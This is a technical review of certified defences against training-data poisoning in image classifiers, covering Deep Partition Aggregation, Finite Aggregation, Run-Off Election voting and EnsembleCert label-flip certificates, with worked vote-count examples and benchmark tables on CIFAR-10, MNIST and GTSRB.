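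The certificate fails for two poisoned samples, because 3 + 3 = 6 exceeds the lead of 4. Two samples could in fact change the prediction here. If the attacker poisons the partition that feeds models 2 and 3 and the one that feeds models 4 and 5, all four models could switch to dog. Dog would then have six votes and cat four.

The gain depends on which models share a partition. If the six cat votes had come from models 0 to 5, five partitions would each have supplied training data to two of those models. Poisoning one of these partitions could reduce cat's lead by 4 votes, and FA would have done no better than DPA with the same vote shares.

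### How much reuse can add

Poisoning one partition can narrow the vote gap by at most 2d, because only d models train on it and each can narrow the gap by at most two. Assuming the full 2d for every poisoned sample gives DPA's formula, applied to the same kd votes. FA counts 2d or less per sample, so its certified radius is never smaller than the one from DPA's formula. This holds when both certificates are computed for the same trained models. A separately trained DPA ensemble has different models and votes, and it can have a larger radius on some inputs.

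The two radii are equal whenever the attacker can find enough partitions whose models all vote for the winner, c. This is easy when d is small. Suppose that 60% of the models vote for c and that their votes are independent. With d = 2, both models that use a partition vote for c 36% of the time. If k = 50, there are 100 partitions, so the attacker has about 36 to choose from, far more than the radius. With d = 16, the chance that all the models that use a partition vote for c is about 0.03%, so the attacker would probably find no such partition even among 800. The models that use a given partition now usually split their votes in about the same proportions as the whole ensemble, so the attacker has to choose partitions where some of the models already vote against c.

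This also limits the benefit. Let m be the normalised margin between c and c′. Each model uses d partitions, so its vote appears in d of the packages, and the average of L_j over all partitions works out at d(1 + m). The r largest values add up to at least r times this average. For the certificate to hold, their sum must not exceed the gap of kdm votes, so

r ≤ km / (1 + m).

DPA's formula gives a radius of about km/2. FA's certificate can raise this by a factor of at most 2/(1 + m), however large d is, so reuse helps most on inputs with narrow margins. With k = 50 and a margin of 0.2, DPA's formula gives a radius of 5 and FA's can give at most 8. With a margin of 0.8, DPA's gives 20 and FA's at most 22. When the vote is unanimous, FA cannot improve on DPA, because the largest possible radius is k/2 under either formula.

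In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi give a more general reason to expect a limited gain. They conjecture that the largest number of poisoned samples any defence can tolerate grows in proportion to N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learning algorithm needs to classify the input correctly. If they are right, DPA and FA would come within a constant factor of this limit when their base models use that algorithm. Sharing out the data better could then improve the constant, but not the rate of growth.

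### Charging twice for the same model

FA's certified radius, unlike DPA's, may be smaller than the votes would justify, because the certificate adds up the vote losses from separate partitions and so can count a model they share more than once.

A variation on the toy example with k = 8 and d = 2 shows the effect. There are now 16 models, and each partition again goes to two consecutive ones. Models 0, 1 and 2 vote for cat, and the votes of models 3 to 15 alternate between another class and cat. Cat gets nine votes in all, dog, deer and bird get two each, and frog gets one. Cat wins ties because it has the lowest index.

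Cat leads dog by 7 votes. Two partitions each feed two cat models, so poisoning either one can reduce the lead by 4. The certificate adds these reductions to get 8, which exceeds the lead, so it does not certify a radius of 2. But the two partitions share model 1, so poisoning both can turn only three models, which narrows the gap by 6. The attacker does better by poisoning one of them and a separate partition that feeds a cat model and a deer model. This narrows the gap by 4 + 3 = 7 and leaves cat and dog tied at six votes, and cat wins the tie. Deer and bird are in the same position as dog, and frog is further behind. No two poisoned samples can change the prediction, so the true radius is at least 2, but the certified radius is 1.

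Avoiding double counting requires finding the attacker's best combination of partitions. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, study this problem for ensembles that predict a number, such as a house price, by taking the median of the models' outputs. They prove that finding the exact radius is NP-hard if partitions can be assigned to models in any pattern, so no known method is fast on every large case. They write the problem as an integer program rather than use a quick approximation, whose margin of error would usually cancel the advantage of overlapping data. Good general-purpose software exists for this type of optimisation problem, and it often finds an optimal or nearly optimal answer within seconds. If it runs out of time, it can usually still return a valid bound. Spending a few seconds on every test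 input is much slower than adding up a sorted list, but it may be worthwhile for a small number of important predictions.

Double counting grows with the size of the attack. With k = 50 and d = 16, twenty partitions chosen at random reach about 270 different models, but the certificate counts 320. An attacker would look for partitions that overlap less, so the true overcount is smaller. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* tested overlap by dividing the pixels of CIFAR-10 images among models that each used 1/25 of them. Overlap raised certified accuracy from 60.8% to 64.3% at a radius of 4 but lowered it from 14.2% to 12.7% at a radius of 12, a pattern the paper attributes to this looseness in the certificate.

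The certificate's looseness can explain why the gain disappears, but not why it turns into a loss, since the certificate is never worse than the simple formula on the same votes. The votes themselves must have been less favourable, and chance is one likely reason. Without overlap there are only 25 models, and a radius of 12 requires all of them to agree. If each model has a 95% chance of voting for the right class, 25 independent models will all do so 28% of the time. The version with overlap had up to 1,000 models, and chance averages out over so many votes that they will almost never come close enough to unanimity to reach the same radius.

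### Measured gains over DPA

Wang and colleagues kept DPA's network design, training settings and datasets so the results would be comparable. The next table gives the certified accuracy they report on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, at attack sizes from 3 to 20. The last column gives the share of test images for which FA's certificate has a larger radius than DPA's formula when both are applied to the same trained models.

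| d | Models | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | r = 20 | Images with a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPA) | 50 | 63.15% | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% | 0% |
| 5 | 250 | 63.55% | 59.01% | 46.62% | 33.56% | 19.63% | 1.49% |
| 8 | 400 | 64.07% | 59.80% | 47.40% | 33.76% | 19.72% | 6.67% |
| 16 | 800 | 64.80% | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% | 22.68% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 65.40% | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% | 37.92% |

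The largest gain that Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is 3.87 percentage points, at r = 10 with d = 32. On MNIST the largest is 3.05 points, from 77.12% to 80.17%, at r = 300 with k = 1,200 and d = 32, which gives an ensemble of 38,400 models. On GTSRB the largest is 4.77 points, from 30.19% to 34.96%, at r = 15 with k = 100 and d = 32.

The GTSRB figure overstates the method's benefit, because k = 100 is a poor choice for an attack of that size. Plain DPA with k = 50 has a certified accuracy of 64.14% at r = 15, almost twice as high, and needs only 50 models where the FA ensemble has 3,200. FA with k = 50 and d = 32 raises this to 66.32%, and that gain of 2.18 points is the more useful measure of what reuse adds here.

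Finite Aggregation's clean accuracy was between 0.40 points lower and 0.44 points higher than DPA's at the same k in all the settings tested. The average accuracy of the base models also stayed nearly the same, as expected, since each is trained on the same amount of data as in DPA.

The last column of the table fits the explanation about mixed packages. With d = 5, the attacker can nearly always find enough partitions whose five models agree, and only 1.49% of images get a larger radius. The effect appears at a smaller d when the base models are less accurate and so agree less often. With k = 250, the average base model is right 35% of the time instead of 56%, and at d = 8 the new certificate improves the radius of 36.07% of images. For most CIFAR-10 images the improvement is small. With k = 50 and d = 32, the images that improve gain an average of 1.18. On MNIST, where radii reach the hundreds,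 58.01% of images improve at d = 32, by an average of 17.91.

The certificate accounts for only part of the difference between the rows. At d = 5, the radius of every image that gains rises by one, which increases certified accuracy at a single attack size. The certificate can therefore add no more than 1.49 points across all attack sizes, but the gains in the five columns add up to 1.89. The rest comes from differences between the trained models, which may be due to chance.

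Rezaei and colleagues measured this random variation by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with k = 50, training DPA 16 times and FA with d = 16 four times. The standard deviation between runs of the same method was typically about 0.2 points. FA's average gain over DPA was 1.58 points at r = 5, 2.04 at r = 10 and 0.84 at r = 15. These gains are smaller than the 2.48, 2.41 and 1.15 in the single runs above, but much too large to be chance. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points in the rows for small d are no larger than the typical variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of a real difference.

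The same caution applies to the few cases where Finite Aggregation did worse than DPA. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and d = 3, its certified accuracy was 0.05 to 0.30 points lower at three of the five attack sizes. On GTSRB with k = 50 and d = 8, it was 0.81 points lower at r = 15. In that run, its base models averaged 73.71% accuracy, against 74.47% for DPA's. With such a small d, the better certificate adds too little to make up for slightly weaker models.

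Weaker base models can also cancel the gain at very large attack sizes. On MNIST at r = 500, Rezaei and colleagues report certified accuracy of 32.42% for DPA, 31.97% for FA with d = 16 and 31.09% for FA with d = 32. The average accuracy of the base models fell in the same order, from 76.92% to 76.83% and 76.54%. Only inputs with very wide margins can be certified at this size, and FA's certificate improves little on DPA's for those inputs.

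### Fewer near-ties on traffic signs

The gains usually fade at large attack sizes, but they did not on GTSRB with k = 50. At r = 24, close to the maximum of 25, certified accuracy was 14.27% with DPA and 17.61% with Finite Aggregation at d = 32. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ties.

The tie correction always subtracts one vote, which matters a great deal when there are only 50. A radius of 24 requires a lead of at least 48 after the correction. If 49 models agree and the last one votes for a class with a lower index, the lead is 48, the correction reduces it to 47, and the radius drops to 23. GTSRB has 43 classes, so for most classes, many others have lower indices.

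With d = 32 there are 1,600 votes, and the correction still subtracts only one from the lead. Even if every poisoned sample reduces the lead by the full 64 votes, a radius of 24 requires a lead of 1,536 after the correction. An input with 1,569 votes for the winner and 31 for a lower-indexed rival qualifies, because its corrected lead is 1,537. Its 98.1% agreement is practically the same as the 49 out of 50 that failed in DPA. The benefit is greatest near the maximum radius, where a single vote in DPA decides whether an input qualifies.

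### What a larger d costs

The main drawback of a larger d is the extra computation, since it does not leave each model with less data, as a larger k does. For CIFAR-10 with k = 250, Rezaei and colleagues trained the 250 models for DPA in about 3 hours on one graphics card, while the 4,000 models for FA with d = 16 took about 47.3 hours. Every prediction also requires votes from d times as many models.

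Training more models brings diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, going from 50 models to 800 adds 2.41 points at r = 10, and the next 800 models add 1.46. At r = 20, the same two steps add 0.54 and 0.03 points. A small d is a poor compromise because it multiplies the training computation while the attacker can still find partitions whose models all agree. In these experiments, the gains became dependable only at d = 16 or more. For large attack sizes, a second round of voting among DPA's existing models often achieves more with no extra training.

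## Holding a second round of voting: Run-Off Election

A plurality vote counts only each model's first choice. In the earlier DPA example, 30 of the 50 models voted for class 3, 12 for class 5 and 8 for class 1, giving a certified radius of 9. The eight votes for class 1 did not affect the margin between classes 3 and 5. But each model computes a score for every class and votes for the highest-scoring one, so those eight models also rank class 3 against class 5. Run-Off Election (ROE), the voting rule that Rezaei and colleagues proposed, uses these rankings. It can replace the plurality vote in DPA or FA without changing the training, as long as the models output their class scores as well as their votes.

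### The two rounds

1. In the first round, every model votes for the class it scores highest. The two classes with the most votes go through.
2. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of those two classes it scores higher. The class with more votes is the prediction.

Ties in either round go to the class with the lower index.

Suppose seven models classify a photograph, and the classes in index order are cat, dog, deer and bird. Three models choose cat, two choose dog, one chooses deer and one chooses bird. Cat and dog go through to the second round. If the four models that did not choose cat all rank it second, the deer and bird models now vote for cat, and cat beats dog by five votes to two.

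A plurality vote would also predict cat, but with a certified radius of 0, because one poisoned sample could switch a model's vote from cat to dog and put dog ahead by three votes to two. Under ROE, cat would still win the second round by four votes to three after the same switch.

The first-round leader can also lose the second round. If the deer and bird models both preferred dog, dog would win by four votes to three. On clean data, ROE and the plurality vote give different predictions only when the runner-up wins. The changed prediction can correct a mistake or create one, so clean accuracy may rise or fall slightly.

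### How an attacker can change the result

Let c be the class that wins the second round and s the class it beats there. An attacker has two ways to stop c from winning:

- **Push c out in the first round.** Two other classes must both overtake c.
- **Beat c in the second round.** Some class c′ must take the other place in the second round, and then more models must prefer c′ to c. If c′ is s, it already has the place. Any other class must first overtake s.

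To certify the prediction, the defender works out the fewest poisoned samples that could make each route succeed. Both calculations use the gap between two classes,

g(c, c′) = n_c − n_c′ + [c′ > c],

where n_c and n_c′ are vote counts and the last term is 1 if c has the lower index and so wins ties. The gap is the number of votes c′ has to make up to beat c. It is one more than the quantity G in FA's certificate, which is the number of votes c can afford to lose.

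The one-against-one certificate, V1(c, c′), is the fewest poisoned samples with which c′ could overtake c. In DPA each sample can close the gap by at most two votes, so V1 is half the gap, rounded up, or zero if c′ is already ahead. The two-against-one certificate, V2(c; c₁, c₂), is the number needed for c₁ and c₂ both to overtake c. The cost of each route is then:

- A = the smallest V2(c; c₁, c₂) over all pairs of rivals, using first-round votes.
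- B = the smallest value, over all rivals c′, of the larger of V1(s, c′) in the first round and V1(c, c′) in the second.

B takes the larger of its two terms instead of their sum because the same poisoned sample can help the attacker in both rounds. A model trained on that sample can vote for deer in the first round and prefer deer to cat in the second.

The attacker will choose the route that requires less poisoning, so the final value is m = min(A, B). The values for the seven-model example are as follows.

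| Attacker's plan | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|
| Dog beats cat in the second round | 2 |
| Deer overtakes dog, then beats cat in the second round | 3 |
| Bird overtakes dog, then beats cat in the second round | 3 |
| Dog and deer both overtake cat in the first round | 2 |
| Dog and bird both overtake cat in the first round | 2 |
| Deer and bird both overtake cat in the first round | 2 |

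Here m is 2. Rezaei and colleagues' theorem covers only attacks of size strictly less than m, so the certified radius is m − 1 = 1. A program that reports m as the radius overstates every certificate by one.

Mixing two definitions of the gap causes the opposite error. Ooi's student thesis at Imperial College London, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, gives the one-against-one formula with G in place of g but still subtracts one at the end. For a class that leads by 18 votes and wins ties, this gives a radius of 8, which is valid but smaller than the 9 that could be certified.

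### Two rivals overtaking one class

To push c out of the first round, the attacker must get two rivals, c₁ and c₂, to overtake it. This takes more poisoned samples than getting one rival past c, but fewer than the total for getting each past c separately. Changing a vote from c to c₁ narrows c's lead over c₁ by two votes, and also narrows its lead over c₂ by one because c has lost a vote. The attacker has to find the best way to divide the poisoned samples between the two rivals.

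For DPA+ROE, Rezaei and colleagues find the best division with dynamic programming, which means solving small cases first and building larger ones from them. Let dp[i, j] be the number of poisoned samples needed when the two gaps are i and j. If both gaps are at least 2,

dp[i, j] = 1 + min( dp[i − 2, j − 1], dp[i − 1, j − 2] ).

If either gap is 1 or less, dp[i, j] is half the larger gap, rounded up. The attacker then only has to target the larger gap, because the first vote taken from c closes the smaller one.

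With two gaps of 4, the first sample might turn a vote for c into a vote for c₁, which leaves gaps of 2 and 3. For those gaps,

dp[2, 3] = 1 + min( dp[0, 2], dp[1, 1] ) = 1 + min(1, 1) = 2,

so dp[4, 4] = 3. Closing a single gap of 4 takes only two samples, and closing two such gaps separately would take four. In general, each sample reduces the sum of the two gaps by at most three. Two equally distant rivals therefore need about a third more poisoned samples to push c out than one of them would need to overtake it.

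The table of dp values does not depend on the test input, so a program fills it once and then looks up every pair of rival classes for each input. There are 36 such pairs on CIFAR-10 and 861 on GTSRB.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, which uses ROE in its defence based on groups of pixels, restates the procedure so that it returns the radius directly. The paper gives two versions of the starting condition. The version in the main text uses the larger gap and gives the same radii as the rule above. The version in the appendix uses the smaller gap, so it returns a radius of zero whenever one of the two rivals is very close to c or already ahead of it, even if the other is far behind. Certificates computed with the appendix version are valid, but many of them are much too small.

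### When the second round helps

In the second round, c's lead over a rival equals its first-round lead, plus the number of models that voted for neither class in the first round but rank c higher, minus the number of those that rank the rival higher. ROE therefore increases the winner's lead when most of these remaining models rank it above the rival.

In the example with 50 models, suppose the models that chose class 5 all prefer class 3 to class 1. The radius under ROE is then 5 plus the number of class 1 models that prefer class 3 to class 5. If all eight do, class 3 wins the second round 38 to 12 and the radius is 13. If none do, it wins 30 to 20 and the radius is 5. DPA's radius is 9 in both cases. ROE can therefore give a smaller radius than DPA for some inputs, whereas FA's certificate is never worse than DPA's formula on the same votes. ROE does better on average because models that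 don't choose the right class often rank it above the other leading candidate.

The second round can also help with large attacks, where FA's advantage usually shrinks. Suppose that on GTSRB the class with the lowest index receives 38 of 50 votes and twelve other classes receive one each. The plurality radius is 18, and FA's radius could be at most 21 with the same vote shares. If the twelve models that voted for other classes all rank the winning class second, it wins the second round 49 to 1, and ROE's radius is 24, close to the maximum of 25.

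With only two classes, both always reach the second round, and every model has already voted for one of them. ROE is then identical to a plurality vote, so it has no advantage for a spam filter that labels email as spam or genuine.

### Combining ROE with Finite Aggregation

For FA+ROE, the defender computes V1 from the poisoning powers in FA's certificate. These are added from largest to smallest until their total reaches the gap g, and V1 is the number of partitions needed. The second-round calculation is simpler because every model prefers one of the two classes. If a_j of the d models that use partition j prefer c, the partition's poisoning power is 2a_j.

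For two rivals, Rezaei and colleagues bound the sum of the two gaps. For c to drop out, both gaps must fall to zero or below, so their sum must too. The most one model can contribute to this drop depends on its original vote.

| Original first-round vote | Largest reduction in the summed gap |
|---|---|
| For c | 3 |
| For a class other than c, c₁ or c₂ | 1 |
| For c₁ or c₂ | 0 |

A model that votes for c₁ adds nothing to its partition's power, because moving its vote to c₂ narrows one gap by one and widens the other by one. If ten of a partition's 16 models vote for c, four for c₁ or c₂, and two for other classes, the partition's power against the pair is 3 × 10 + 2 = 32. The defender again adds the largest powers until they reach g(c, c₁) + g(c, c₂). The number of partitions added is a lower bound on the number the attacker must poison.

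This bound can be weak when one rival is already ahead of c. With gaps of −10 and 40, the sum is 30, but the attacker still has to close a gap of 40. Because the attacker must close each gap, a program can also compute V1 for each rival and keep the largest of those two values and this bound. Taking the largest value does not remove the double counting that loosens FA's certificate.

### Gains over the plurality vote

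Rezaei and colleagues found that adding ROE to DPA or FA raised certified accuracy by up to 3 or 4 percentage points. Ooi later retrained the ensembles on the same three datasets and tested each on 10,000 images. The next table gives the certified accuracy from these runs, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, k = 1,200 for MNIST, and d = 16 for FA.

| Dataset | r | DPA | DPA+ROE | FA | FA+ROE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
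| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 63.41% | 64.06% | 64.56% | 65.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 58.71% | 59.82% | 60.00% | 61.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.30% | 48.99% | 48.16% | 50.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 19.46% | 21.36% | – | – |
| GTSRB | 5 | 82.62% | 83.03% | 82.27% | 82.38% |
| GTSRB | 10 | 75.40% | 76.36% | 74.42% | 75.40% |
| GTSRB | 15 | 65.65% | 67.85% | – | – |
| GTSRB | 20 | 51.16% | 53.24% | – | – |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.09% | 92.38% | – | – |
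| MNIST | 200 | 86.35% | 87.45% | – | – |
| MNIST | 300 | 77.24% | 79.50% | – | – |
| MNIST | 500 | 32.44% | 37.03% | – | – |

ROE improves on the plurality vote in every row. The gain over DPA is below half a point for the smallest attacks on GTSRB and MNIST, about 2 points for most of the larger ones, and 4.59 points on MNIST at r = 500. The gain over FA ranges from 0.11 to 2.58 points. The table omits FA for the largest attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB because those results cover only 100 test images, and Ooi did not run FA on MNIST.

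The GTSRB gains are slightly less certain than the others. The thesis gives the same four per-input figures for DPA+ROE as for a different ensemble with 16 times as many models, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The gains in the table are still plausible for plain DPA, because at r = 10 ROE adds 0.96 points to DPA and a similar 0.98 to FA, which has its own figures.

### Fifty models against eight hundred

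DPA+ROE often matches or beats FA with far fewer models. On CIFAR-10, it uses 50 models to FA's 800, yet trails by only 0.50 points at r = 3 and 0.18 at r = 5, and leads by 0.83 at r = 10. On GTSRB, it leads at both attack sizes for which the table allows a comparison. On MNIST at r = 500, it reaches 37.03%, well above the 31.97% that Rezaei and colleagues report for FA with d = 16.

DPA+ROE trains much faster than FA because its second round requires no new models. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, DPA+ROE takes about 3 hours to train, the same as DPA, while FA with d = 16 takes 47.3 hours. Prediction also takes less compute with DPA+ROE than with FA. For a developer who already has a DPA ensemble with more than two classes, ROE is the obvious first improvement to try.

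Those hours apply when every base model has the same architecture, whatever the size of the ensemble. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, question that practice because a model trained on a small share of the data may not need a large network. They divided the width of each layer by the square root of the number of models. On a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million training images, a DPA ensemble of 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide model trained on all the data. The ensemble was still slower at prediction, taking 77.9 seconds for 50,000 images, compared with 13.6 seconds for the single model.

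Narrower networks could also reduce the computation FA needs, but they might lower its accuracy. Each FA model learns from as much data as a DPA model with the same k, but would have to do the same task with a smaller network to offset the computation for the extra models. Wang and Feizi tested only DPA.

### Several seeds for each partition

Rezaei and colleagues also propose DPA*, a boosted version of DPA. It trains d models on each partition, using different random seeds, and averages their class scores. The partition casts one vote based on these averages. A poisoned sample can still affect only one partition's vote, so the certificates for DPA and ROE apply unchanged.

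Averaging makes each vote less dependent on the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. On a difficult image, an unlucky seed can give the wrong class. Boosted DPA and FA both need d times as much training as DPA, but boosted DPA uses the extra computation to make the votes less random, while FA uses it to train models on overlapping datasets.

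In Ooi's experiments, boosting raised certified accuracy against large attacks more than ROE did. On CIFAR-10 at r = 20, changing the vote from plurality to ROE raised it from 19.46% to 21.36%, and training 16 models per partition then raised it to 27.43%. On MNIST at r = 500, the same two steps raised it from 32.44% to 37.03% and then to 43.87%.

With the same number of trained models, boosted DPA+ROE also compares well with FA+ROE. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.29 points behind at r = 3, but ahead by 0.30 at r = 5 and 2.05 at r = 10. It has a further advantage in collective certified accuracy, which Ooi computed by using an integer program to search for the most damaging single attack on each batch of images. Boosted DPA still casts only 50 votes per image, so the search could handle batches of 500 images at r = 10, giving a collective certified accuracy of 58.41%. The overlapping training sets in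 FA+ROE made the search much harder, so Ooi used batches of 40 and obtained 55.61%. Part of that difference comes from the batch size, since a larger batch forces the attacker to spread the same poisoned samples over more images.

### The 27-point gain

Rezaei and colleagues report that boosted DPA+ROE improves on the best previous method by about 12 to 27 points. The lower figure is well supported, since on MNIST at r = 500, Ooi's 43.87% is 11.90 points above their result for FA with d = 16.

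The upper figure is doubtful. It matches Rezaei and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10 at r = 20 with k = 50 and 32 models per partition, where they report a certified accuracy of 47.61%, against 19.93% for FA with the same d. Ooi reports 27.56% for the same setting. With 16 models per partition, both report about 27%. Going from 16 to 32 models therefore adds about 20 points in Rezaei and colleagues' results but 0.13 in Ooi's.

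The smaller effect is much easier to explain. Averaging d models divides the variance from the seeds by d, so going from 16 to 32 models only raises the reduction from about 94% to about 97%. A jump of 20 points would need some other cause, such as a reporting error or a change in training like stronger data augmentation.

The second round of voting accounts for about 2 of the nearly 28 points gained over FA, and averaging over seeds accounts for about 6. Neither should be credited with the other 20 points until someone reproduces them. A realistic gain over FA for boosted DPA+ROE on CIFAR-10 at r = 20 is 7 or 8 points.

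### Later work on the vote

Researchers have since applied ROE to other kinds of ensemble. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* uses it with models that each see a different group of pixels, so an attacker who controls one pixel in every training and test image can change only one vote. With 180 models on CIFAR-10, ROE certified 41.60% of images against 24 altered pixels, compared with 38.53% for a plurality vote. ROE raised the best median radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. These radii count pixels rather than training samples, but they show that a second round can help ensembles that divide the data differently from DPA.

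More recent methods have tended to improve parts of the defence other than the voting rule. Gosch and colleagues extend partitioning to graphs, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label flips each base model can withstand, but both use a plurality vote rather than ROE.

A certificate that combines ROE with knowledge of the base models would need a separate proof for each pair of classes that could meet in the run-off. A proof that poisoning cannot change a model's first choice covers only its first-round vote. In the second round, the model may have to choose between two other classes, and the attacker might be able to reverse that preference without changing the first choice.

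## Using knowledge of how the base models learn

The certificates for DPA, FA and ROE all assume that one poisoned sample gives the attacker control of every model trained on it, which is often too pessimistic. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that poisoning a partition may do little harm, depending on the learning task. If the CIFAR-10 training set is split among ten models, each learns from 5,000 images, and one wrong label among 5,000 will rarely change a model's vote.

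Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop this assumption for label flips. Their method, EnsembleCert, uses the number of flips needed to change each base model's vote to find the attack on the whole ensemble that needs the fewest flips. Researchers call such a certificate white-box because it uses knowledge of the models' inner workings, and call one based only on votes black-box.

### Seven models, counted in label flips

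Suppose seven models classify a photograph. Four vote for cat, two for dog and one for deer, and cat has the lowest class index. Vote counting gives a radius of 1, because switching two models from cat to dog would put dog ahead by four votes to two. The table gives made-up figures for the number of labels an attacker would have to flip in each model's partition to get a particular vote.

| Model | Current vote | Flips needed for a dog vote | Flips needed for a deer vote |
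|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Cat | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | Cat | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Cat | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | Deer | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Dog | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | Dog | 0 | 6 |

The smallest successful attack takes seven flips, so the certified radius is 6. Five flips change model 2's vote from cat to dog, and two change model 1's vote from cat to deer. Dog then wins with three votes, against two each for cat and deer. Making deer win would take nine flips.

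The calculation has to include votes moved to a third class, as well as models that did not vote for the winner. In this example, an attacker needs only seven flips. Counting only switches from cat to dog would suggest a radius of 9, because the two easiest switches take ten flips together.

### Combining the costs across the ensemble

Let F(i, c) be the smallest number of labels in partition i that an attacker must flip to make model i vote for class c. It is zero for the class the model already votes for. If the ensemble predicts c, EnsembleCert computes the radius in three steps:

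1. Compute F for every model and every class.
2. For each rival c′, find the cheapest set of vote changes that puts c′ ahead of c.
3. Take the smallest of these totals and subtract one.

Step 2 is an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a new vote v_i for each of the k models so as to minimise

F(1, v_1) + F(2, v_2) + … + F(k, v_k),

subject to n_c′ ≥ n_c + [c < c′], where n_c and n_c′ are the vote counts after the attack. With ten classes and 50 models there are 10^50 possible vote patterns, far too many to check one by one.

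The problem is easier to handle because c′ only has to overtake c, and the other classes can be ignored. If a third class finishes first instead, the attack has still changed the prediction, so that class could have won with the same amount of poisoning or less. The minimum poisoning needed across all rivals is therefore the same as if c′ had to beat every class.

Second, only a few changes to each model's vote are worth considering. The attacker can switch a vote from c to c′, which narrows the gap by two, or from c to whichever other class takes the fewest flips, which narrows it by one. Switching a vote from a third class to c′ also narrows it by one. Choosing among these changes is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items that reach a required total value with the least total weight. A program goes through the models one at a time and records the fewest flips that narrow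 the gap by each possible amount. The program runs once for each rival class, and the time per run grows with the square of the number of models.

If every vote change takes one flip, EnsembleCert's radius equals the ordinary vote-counting radius. No vote change can take fewer, so EnsembleCert's radius is never smaller than the vote-counting radius for the same ensemble. If a developer can only find a lower bound on the number of flips needed for some vote changes, the certificate remains valid, but its radius may be smaller than necessary.

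### Finding the cost of changing one model

Computing F is the hard part because every flipped label changes the course of training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced LabelCert, an exact method for very wide neural networks that is practical only for a few hundred training samples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' second method, ScaLabelCert, makes the approach fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

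Both methods use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly training a network on one sample affects its output for another. For samples i and j, the kernel entry Q_ij is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at the two samples, averaged over random starting weights. Training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to fitting a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between the test input and each training sample. The type of kernel method depends on the loss function.

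With a soft-margin loss, the equivalent model is a support vector machine. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, its prediction for a test input t is the sign of

α_1 y_1 Q_t1 + α_2 y_2 Q_t2 + … + α_n y_n Q_tn,

where y_i is the label of training sample i and α_i is a weight between 0 and C. The developer chooses C, which limits how much any one sample can count. Normally, flipping one label can change all the weights, which is why LabelCert is so slow.

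ScaLabelCert uses a C small enough that every weight equals C whatever the labels are, which holds whenever C times the largest row sum of |Q_ij| is at most 1. The prediction is then a vote of the training labels, weighted by each training sample's similarity to the test sample.

To change such a vote with the fewest label flips, an attacker flips the labels with the largest contributions first until the total becomes negative. Each flip reverses the sign of that label's contribution. Suppose five training samples contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 in favour of the current prediction, for a total of 9. Flipping the first label reduces the total to 1, and flipping the second as well reduces it to −5, so changing this model's vote takes two flips. Finding the exact minimum number of flips requires little more than sorting a list, so it takes about n log n steps for n training samples.

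With a squared-error loss, the equivalent model is kernel regression. Its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels, with weights (Q + λI)⁻¹Q_t. Here Q is the kernel matrix of the training samples, Q_t contains their similarities to the test input, I is the identity matrix and λ is the regularisation strength. The weights do not depend on the labels, so the same method works without restricting C. Stronger regularisation generally makes the model less sensitive to individual labels.

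With more than two classes, ScaLabelCert still gives the exact radius of a single model. But computing the fewest label flips needed to make a model vote for a particular class is NP-hard, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds on that number. These give upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's radius, which were nearly equal in the experiments. The lower bound is the valid certificate.

### Ten partitions against a thousand

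Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested EnsembleCert on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the image features that Levine and Feizi had trained for SS-DPA, their defence against label flips. The next table compares the median radius, in label flips, of strongly regularised kernel regression (λ = 100 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST) with that of SS-DPA. For the smallest ensembles, the last column gives the largest radius that vote counting could certify.

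| Dataset | Partitions | EnsembleCert with kernel regression | SS-DPA with Levine and Feizi's base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | at most 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 | 392 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | at most 6 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 | 485 |

The gain is very large for small ensembles. Even if all ten CIFAR-10 models agree, an attacker can change the prediction by changing five or six of their votes, so a radius of 219 means that changing each vote takes about 40 flips on average.

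The paper's main claim is that EnsembleCert certifies up to 26.5% more label flips on CIFAR-10 with 100 times fewer partitions. This compares medians of 219 and 173 flips, both from the same strongly regularised kernel regression. SS-DPA had already reached 392 with 1,000 partitions and ordinary linear classifiers on the same kind of features. The two papers define the median differently, but this does not explain the gap. Mohgaonkar and colleagues include only correctly classified images, while Levine and Feizi count misclassified images as failures, so using the stricter definition for both could only widen SS-DPA's lead.

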